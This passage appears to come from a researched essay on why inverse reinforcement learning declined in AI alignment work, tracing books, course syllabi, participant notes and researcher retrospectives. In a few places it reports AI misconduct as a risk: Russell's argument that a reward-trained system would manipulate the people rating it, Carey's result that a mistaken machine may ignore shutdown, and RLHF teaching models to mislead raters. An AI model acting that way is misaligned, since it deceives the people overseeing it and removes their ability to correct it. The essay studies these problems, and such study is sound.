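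Machines may also change what people want. Russell thinks social media algorithms have made some users' politics more extreme because people with extreme views click more predictably. He sees no way to forbid all such influence, since any useful household robot would affect its owner's preferences. He suggests machines might learn which kinds of change people accept, such as those from travel or long reflection, but he doesn't give a method for doing this.

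Russell includes roughly coherent and more or less stable human preferences among the assumptions without which "we might as well go home". Shah had questioned a similar assumption in the podcast interview. Russell himself calls changing preferences a serious philosophical challenge to the very idea of provably beneficial AI. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he reports that researchers had extended assistance games to people who are imperfectly rational or don't know their own preferences, but he still lists changing preferences as an open problem.

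Russell was also suspicious of training by human feedback, three years before InstructGPT. He argues that if people train a system by reinforcement learning and supply the rewards themselves, the system will inevitably learn to control those people and force them to give it the highest rewards. This objection applies to machines that value the ratings themselves. The method of Christiano and colleagues treats ratings as evidence about a hidden reward, which is closer to Russell's own proposal. *Human Compatible* gave readers little reason to expect that human feedback would soon become the standard method.

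### What reviewers and journalists passed on

When the book was new, Rohin Shah praised it in a newsletter and agreed with much of it, including the move away from fixed objectives. Shah thought a model connecting preferences to behaviour would be "extremely hard to get completely right". A machine that lets people switch it off might not need a perfect model, because people could correct its mistakes as they noticed them, but Shah was not sure this would be enough.

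Shah also described two objections to the off-switch argument. Ryan Carey had shown that a machine with wrong beliefs about what people want may ignore an instruction to shut down, which is when people would most need it to obey. Yudkowsky had argued that an uncertain machine would eventually learn all it could and then optimise its best guess, with no further reason to defer. Shah replied that this is dangerous only if the machine's beliefs are wrong, because a machine with correct beliefs would already know that people don't want to die. Shah thought that Russell's advice never to exclude a hypothesis could work in principle but might need too much computation, and found it unclear how it would handle changing preferences.

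People who heard about the book from journalists got a simpler version. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) printed the three principles, but introduced them by saying that a machine's only goal should be to learn more about people's preferences. A machine with only that goal would keep asking the commuter about trains and never buy her a ticket. The page for the Preposterous Universe podcast interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* describes Russell's idea as programming computers to work out our goals by observing how we behave, but omits the account of human error that such a computer would need.

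At least one reader new to alignment noticed the gap without relying on the theorem. In *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, this reader summarised the last third of the book and listed six worries. One was that people want different things from one minute to the next and are often irrational. The reader understood Russell's answer to be that better psychology would eventually reveal people's true preferences, and found this "kinda sketchy". Another was that the necessary research might require an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous.

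### Inverse reinforcement learning in *The Alignment Problem*

The inference chapter of Christian's book covers IRL and its cooperative version. He went over much of the same history in 80,000 Hours' *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, a podcast interview from March 2021. He starts with children of about 18 months, who will pick up a clothes peg that an adult can't reach, or open a cabinet for someone whose hands are full. They can tell what the adult is trying to do years before they understand that other people have different beliefs. IRL is an attempt to give machines a similar ability.

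Christian then explains why inferring a goal can be easier than copying behaviour. In a simple driving simulator, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had a machine infer what a driver was trying to do. Drivers mostly want to avoid crashing, drive at the speed limit, and stay to the right unless they are passing. Those goals fit in one sentence, but a list of the right action for every arrangement of traffic would be enormous. His other example is the helicopter program that outflew its human pilot.

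He then turns to the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which he calls a key link between the helicopter work and modern alignment research. He was struck by how little information people had to give the robot to teach it a backflip. They made about 900 comparisons, each with two possible answers, which amounts to at most about 900 bits. By 2021 researchers were applying similar methods to language models, for example to teach them to summarise texts.

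In Christian's account, learning from human feedback continued IRL with different methods. When the interviewer asked how excited the field was about IRL, he called it "one of the major thrusts of AI safety research" and mentioned both Russell's group and Leike's work on reward modelling. Christian was affiliated with Russell's centre at Berkeley, which may have made him more favourable to its approach, but his history matches how Leike and colleagues had classified the methods in 2018.

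Christian was less confident about complicated values. He didn't think a machine could easily be taught what a good society looks like by asking people which of two imagined *New York Times* front pages from 2030 showed a happier world. He also knew someone with an alcohol addiction whose social media feed had learned that pictures of alcohol held their attention. The case resembles that of Bob, the smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's essay. Christian pointed out that someone who can't resist a drink in the fridge may still pour away all the alcohol in the house, and that this is also a choice. He thought researchers had no good formal models of such second-order wishes, and worried that companies would become very good at optimising for an impoverished picture of what people want.

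His book and Russell's fit the introductory course as Ngo first taught it in early 2021 better than they fit the later versions, since Ngo could revise the syllabus every few months and the books stayed the same. A reader of *Human Compatible* who took the course with the late-2022 curriculum would have found Christiano's objection among the core readings and CIRL, the book's central proposal, among the optional ones.

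### Inferring values and instilling them

Ord, who commented on an early draft of Russell's book, takes a less hopeful view in *The Precipice*, a survey of threats to humanity's future. He writes that human values are too complex and subtle to specify by hand, and that researchers can't yet infer their full complexity from behaviour. Even if they could, he adds, nobody knows how to combine into one account the values of people who disagree with each other, change their minds and are unsure what they value. He estimates that there is about a one in ten chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

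Of these writers, Ord comes closest to the conclusion of the *Value Learning* essays. But he describes a limit on what researchers can do so far and offers no proof that they must fail. Much of his concern is about combining the values of many people. A reader would learn that the problem was unsolved, but would have no reason to think anyone had abandoned it.

Shah had already raised a different worry about Russell's plan in his newsletter. *Human Compatible* gives the impression that, with one person and one robot, safety only requires the machine to optimise the right objective. Shah thought that powerful AI might come from learning alone, and that a system produced this way could pursue an objective other than the one its makers chose.

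Yudkowsky and Soares put this problem at the centre of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training rather than building them piece by piece, so nobody decides in detail what a system will want. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contained energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Similarly, a system trained to be helpful might come to want something that only resembled helpfulness during training.

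They are therefore pessimistic mainly about instilling values in an AI, as Soares had said in the dispute with Barnett. A good theory of human error would remove much of the difficulty Ord describes but would hardly affect theirs.

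## How far the readings fixed one explanation

A syllabus shows what organisers asked people to read, but not whether anyone read it, agreed with it, or thought it explained why researchers stopped working on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Someone could accept all of Christiano's essay on goal inference and still believe that IRL declined because human feedback was cheaper to collect. There is strong evidence that the introductory course was popular and widely copied. There is much less evidence that participants accepted the argument, and hardly any that they thought it explained IRL's decline.

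### How many people the essay reached

AGI Safety Fundamentals began in early 2021 with ten participants, all leaders of AI safety groups whom the organisers hoped to train as facilitators. That summer the organisers accepted 168 people and found 28 facilitators. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports 450 applications and 342 offers for the round that began in January 2022. BlueDot's *About us* puts the number of people trained at 900 for 2023, 3,500 for 2024 and more than 10,000 by 2026, but these figures include courses on AI governance and biosecurity.

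| Round or year | People | Place of Christiano's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 10 | Not on the surviving list |
| Summer 2021 | 168 | No copy of the list found |
| Early 2022 | 342 offered places | Not mentioned in the introduction to its week |
| 2023 | 900, all courses | Main reading in the alignment course |
| 2024 | 3,500, all courses | Optional reading in the alignment course |

The totals therefore greatly overstate how many people had to read the essay. About 100 people took a pilot biosecurity course in 2023, according to BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*, and others studied AI governance. That leaves fewer than 800 who could have had the essay as a main reading that year. An unknown number used the late-2022 text, which also assigned the essay.

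A few hundred readers can still matter in a small field. BlueDot Impact found that 123 of the 342 people who received offers in 2022 were later working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when they applied. But their version of the course taught IRL as a core technique, and the ten group leaders in the first round had studied assistance games, so the participants best placed to pass on what they had learned were not the ones required to read the objection.

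University groups spread the syllabus further. AISIG, an AI safety group in Groningen, advertises the course in *Signup for our Technical AI Safety course* by naming other groups that chose it, at Delft, Harvard, Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford, MIT and Utrecht. AISIG had a reason to make the course sound popular, but the Harvard and MIT groups described their use of it in detail. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, they adapted Ngo's curriculum in autumn 2022 and attracted over 230 applicants. About 130 people enrolled in 13 weekly reading groups, and about 60 were still attending near the end of term.

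The Harvard and MIT organisers used the list with some changes. When a reading went badly with the sections that met early in the week, they tried to replace it before the later sections met. Participants' favourite topics included interpretability, specification gaming (exploiting a badly written objective) and goal misgeneralisation. The organisers didn't say whether they kept Christiano's essay.

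Later adaptations left out value learning, as BlueDot's own course had. *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025) has much of the structure of Ngo's course but no unit on IRL or on inferring values. It teaches the limits of human feedback through work on language models, including a paper on how RLHF can train them to mislead the people who rate them. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) keeps the old course's name, but its outline for the unit on outer alignment lists RLHF and specification gaming and omits IRL. People who took these courses may never have heard of IRL, so they may not know why it declined.

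Books may have reached more newcomers than the course did. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that 66 per cent of participants in a summer programme, most of them undergraduates, had already read a book on AI safety, while 29 per cent had completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or something similar. The retrospective doesn't name the books, but participants who had read *Human Compatible* or *The Alignment Problem* had learned about IRL from writers who thought it promising.

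### What participants took from it

Nobody knows how many of the people assigned the essay read it. BlueDot Impact admits that in 2022 it "had no idea if people were doing the readings" or who attended each session. Participants were probably more diligent than that suggests. In summer 2021, about 120 of the 168 attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. Only 83 people answered a survey, and they were probably among the keenest, but they reported spending 4.8 hours a week on the course, more than the 3.5 hours required.

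*We did AGISF's 8-week course in 3 days. Here's how it went* describes a group, usually of five people, who covered the technical curriculum over a weekend in June 2022. They skimmed each reading in a fifth of the suggested time, then discussed it for about twice as long as they had read. At that pace, a ten-minute essay gets two minutes of reading and four or five of discussion. That is enough to learn that inferring goals is hard, but probably not to notice which assumptions make it hard. The Harvard and MIT groups instead set aside time to read during longer meetings, and found that people understood more.

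A few participants published notes showing what they remembered. In *Week 4*, Walker summarised Christiano's essay and InstructGPT together, as the late-2022 version paired them. Walker understood that the approach depends on how rational the user is, and that the problem is very difficult but gets easier in narrow domains. Walker ended by describing models of human mistakes as a helpful recent development. Walker also credited much of the progress to cognitive science, although Christiano had thought cognitive science more likely to show that the question was badly defined. Walker evidently accepted that goal inference is hard, but treated it as a problem researchers were making progress on.

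In *Artificial General Intelligence Safety Fundamentals Notes*, a participant in the 2023 version of the course called RLHF and IRL "the two techniques used, but not without limitations". The participant said alignment researchers were currently looking at IRL, and summarised several of that week's other readings but not Christiano's essay. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, written by a facilitator, had also described IRL without the objection.

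None of the people who wrote these three sets of notes says that values can't be separated from mistakes, or that researchers had given up on IRL. If the course had persuaded most participants of the first claim, at least one of these writers would probably have said so. But people who publish their notes are not typical participants, and three sets are far too few to estimate what hundreds of others thought.

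The course changed some opinions. In the summer 2021 survey, 42 per cent of respondents said they had become more concerned about the risks of AI and 5 per cent less concerned. One participant remembered a trade-off between AI systems behaving as people expect and finding novel solutions, similar to the one in Ngo's later note on learning from humans. So participants retained general ideas from this part of the subject, but this isn't evidence that they retained a particular argument about IRL.

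### One person in several roles

Many newcomers met the argument outside the course, often through Shah. Shah edited *Value Learning*, wrote the long review of the field, and was the editor and main contributor of the Alignment Newsletter, according to TalkRL. In 2019 Shah also led a question-and-answer session for the AI Safety Reading Group, announced by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in *Rohin Shah Leads Q&A on the Value Learning Sequence* (2019). Shah discussed the same research in interviews on several podcasts.

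Someone who read or heard the argument in several of these places could easily mistake one expert's opinion for a consensus. Suppose a newcomer starts with even odds that ambitious value learning is a dead end, and reasonably doubles the odds each time an independent expert says so. Four such experts would raise the odds to 16 to 1, but one expert saying it in an essay, a newsletter, a review and a podcast should raise them only to 2 to 1.

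But in these many roles, Shah also spread a less pessimistic version. Filan (2020) interviewed Shah for AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, about the experiments on learning people's biases together with their goals. A listener would have heard the problem behind the *Value Learning* essays presented as the starting point for an experiment.

Some people took a broader lesson from the essays before the introductory course existed. In a February 2019 notice to the Cambridge reading group, Garriga Alonso called ambitious value learning the "traditional" agenda and said that Shah challenged the whole framing, and that building safe AGI might require stepping outside it. On this reading, Shah was challenging the idea of an AI that maximises a complete list of human values. The notice did not mention IRL. The group's notice for a session on the assistance-game model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues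 presented IRL as a way to formalise "a potential solution" to aligning an AI's values with its operator's.

The course therefore probably did not create the doubts about ambitious value learning. Before the course began, people often advised beginners to read the Alignment Forum, where Shah had published the essays. Ngo's course helped later newcomers find more quickly the ideas that more persistent beginners had already found.

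People who still valued IRL may also have posted too little on the forum. A commenter on *IRL in General Environments* suggested why researchers had not explained their work there. They might expect readers to reply that none of it mattered, because a superintelligent AI would maximise expected utility anyway. They might also find their reasoning hard to put into words, or see little career benefit in writing forum posts. These are guesses, but if they are right, a syllabus that relied on existing writing for beginners would have had plenty of good criticism of IRL to choose from and few good defences.

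### Degree courses that kept teaching the method

Students who learned about alignment in computer science departments could get a very different impression. Brown spent two lectures on IRL in *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*, a University of Utah course whose dates match autumn 2023. The readings included the paper behind Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator and one on Bayesian IRL, which uses Bayes' rule to update beliefs about reward functions. Students then had nine days for a homework assignment on Bayesian IRL. Two lectures on human feedback followed, with another assignment.

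IRL came up again later in the term, in a lecture on teaching that covered the assistance-game paper, another on combining demonstrations, corrections and preferences, and a guest lecture by Hadfield-Menell. Brown's list includes none of the six essays from the first part of *Value Learning*, nor Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. Students who read the assigned paper by Leike and colleagues carefully would still have come across the theorem, but only after using the method themselves.

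UMass Amherst's *CS 690S*, a graduate course on AI alignment, also required a research project equivalent to about half a conference paper. The student's notes in *CS 690S* (2026) show that the spring course taught several versions of IRL. The first IRL class covered many of the problems raised in the essays, and the risk that a limited set of demonstrations omits something important, such as a crash.

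The class then studied ways to deal with these problems. One method, T-REX, learns a reward function from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. Suppose the commuter records journeys of 60, 50 and 40 minutes and ranks the shorter ones higher. A machine trained on this ranking may learn that shorter is better and choose a 30-minute route that she never took. It can improve on her behaviour without a full theory of her mistakes, because the ranking shows which journeys were worse.

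A related method, D-REX, doesn't need the human ranking. It adds random noise to the imitated behaviour and assumes that more noise makes the result worse, which is another form of assuming a positive β. If the commuter systematically chose the opposite of what she wanted, random changes would tend to improve her journeys, and D-REX would rank the journeys backwards. The lecturer was teaching students to use an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown to be necessary, though the notes don't mention their theorem.

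The student called the idea of keeping a probability distribution over reward functions "incredibly cool" and wondered whether it could improve RLHF, but this is only one person's reaction. The two courses share several readings and methods, so they may reflect one research tradition in robotics and reinforcement learning. They are good evidence that some specialists still considered IRL worth teaching long after the essays appeared, but weak evidence about most newcomers.

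Very few people took such courses at first. *About This Course* (2024) introduced what its instructor believed was only the fifth regular alignment course at a major university, with three of the other four less than six months old. The instructor also complained that many of the field's basic ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that were hard to absorb or evaluate. In early 2024, someone new to alignment was probably much more likely to have taken BlueDot's course than to have done homework on IRL.

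### An account from someone who worked on the method

People who worked on IRL and then moved to other subjects are a better source on why it declined than beginners' notes. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026), Lawrence Chan looks back at a project on assistance games that began during an internship at Berkeley in 2017, before Chan led the simulations of biased people described earlier. Chan recalls a naive version of ambitious value learning from the early to mid 2010s, in which IRL would be applied to a huge record of human behaviour such as the internet. People knew at the time that the plan had many problems.

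Chan's project was about people who don't yet know what they like. Suppose the commuter has never tried cycling to work. A machine that assumes she knows her own tastes will infer that she dislikes cycling because she never asks for a bicycle. It will never offer her one, so she will have no chance to find out whether she likes it. The paper proved that ignoring the fact that a person is still learning what they like can lead to bad results, no matter how long the machine and the person work together.

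The computation was difficult even in small examples. In an ordinary assistance game with ten possible reward functions, the machine tracks ten probabilities. If the person is uncertain too, the machine also has to consider what she might believe. Even with her probabilities rounded to the nearest 10 per cent, she could have any of 92,378 sets of beliefs. Chan gave up on tracking them explicitly and trained a neural network to choose the machine's actions.

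Chan explains the decline of assistance games mostly on practical grounds. They were too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings, and by 2022 training a reward model on people's preferences had become the default, in a much cruder form than the theory proposed. Chan also thinks the theory was not very fruitful, and that people have "largely abandoned the study of reward learning formalisms for a reason". Chan mentions the problem of separating values from errors only in a footnote.

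In the second part, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan still thinks it is important to model how people fall short of rationality, but says it isn't obvious how to build this into an algorithm. Christiano, and Steinhardt and Evans, had warned about a similar problem. The difficulty of modelling people may therefore have contributed to the decline, though Chan does not cite the impossibility theorem as the cause.

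One researcher's memory after seven years can't settle the question. Chan is explaining what happened to assistance games more than to IRL as a whole, and notes that some people, including Skalse, still study IRL for alignment. But Chan's account fits the third explanation, that more practical methods displaced IRL, much better than the story that researchers understood a theorem and gave up. None of the participants told that story in their notes either, so there is almost no direct evidence that the readings made it the accepted history, although they could have had that effect on people who never wrote down what they thought.

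### How to find out

A survey of former participants could measure what they believe. This is practical, since BlueDot Impact surveyed its alumni about careers in January 2024. A new survey should start with an open question about why fewer alignment researchers work on IRL than in 2017, because a list of possible reasons would suggest answers. Separate questions could then cover whether a machine can infer values from behaviour with no assumptions about people, and whether it can with a few plausible ones. Someone who answers no to the first and yes to the second understands the theorem but doesn't think it rules out IRL.

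Comparing rounds would help to show whether the essay made a difference. If 30 per cent of people assigned the essay named the separation problem as the cause, compared with 15 per cent of people not assigned it, a survey would need about 120 answers from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. About half of the summer 2021 participants answered their feedback form. Even if only a third of the 342 people from 2022 replied, that would be 114 answers, just under the number needed.

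Such a comparison would be seriously confounded by the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the early-2022 round and the 2023 course, because people who took the later course had also seen RLHF succeed. A randomised trial would avoid this. The Harvard and MIT organisers sometimes gave different readings to different sections to see which worked better. A course could do the same with Christiano's essay and another reading of similar length, then ask everyone the open question six months later. BlueDot Impact now has participants tick off each reading, so researchers could also check who had read what they were assigned.

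Participants' beliefs would still not show why researchers left. To find out, someone could ask people who published on IRL between about 2015 and 2019 when and why they changed subject, and check their answers against grant applications and thesis proposals from the time. Roboticists who never read the Alignment Forum would make a useful comparison. If people left because of the theorem, alignment researchers should have left soon after 2017, while the roboticists should have kept working on IRL. If they left because of RLHF, departures should cluster around its successes with language models and include people who had never heard of the theorem.

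A citation trace would take less work. Two people who didn't know when each text was written could classify every sentence that cites Armstrong and Mindermann's paper or Christiano's essay by whether it states the need for assumptions, calls value learning impossible, or gives the objection as the reason researchers dropped IRL. Published papers already cite the theorem in different ways. Leike and colleagues cited it as a shortcoming of IRL, while Reddy and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues, cited it in work that tried to improve the method. The trace would have to include forum posts, talks and course notes as well as papers, because newcomers often repeat an explanation without citing anyone.
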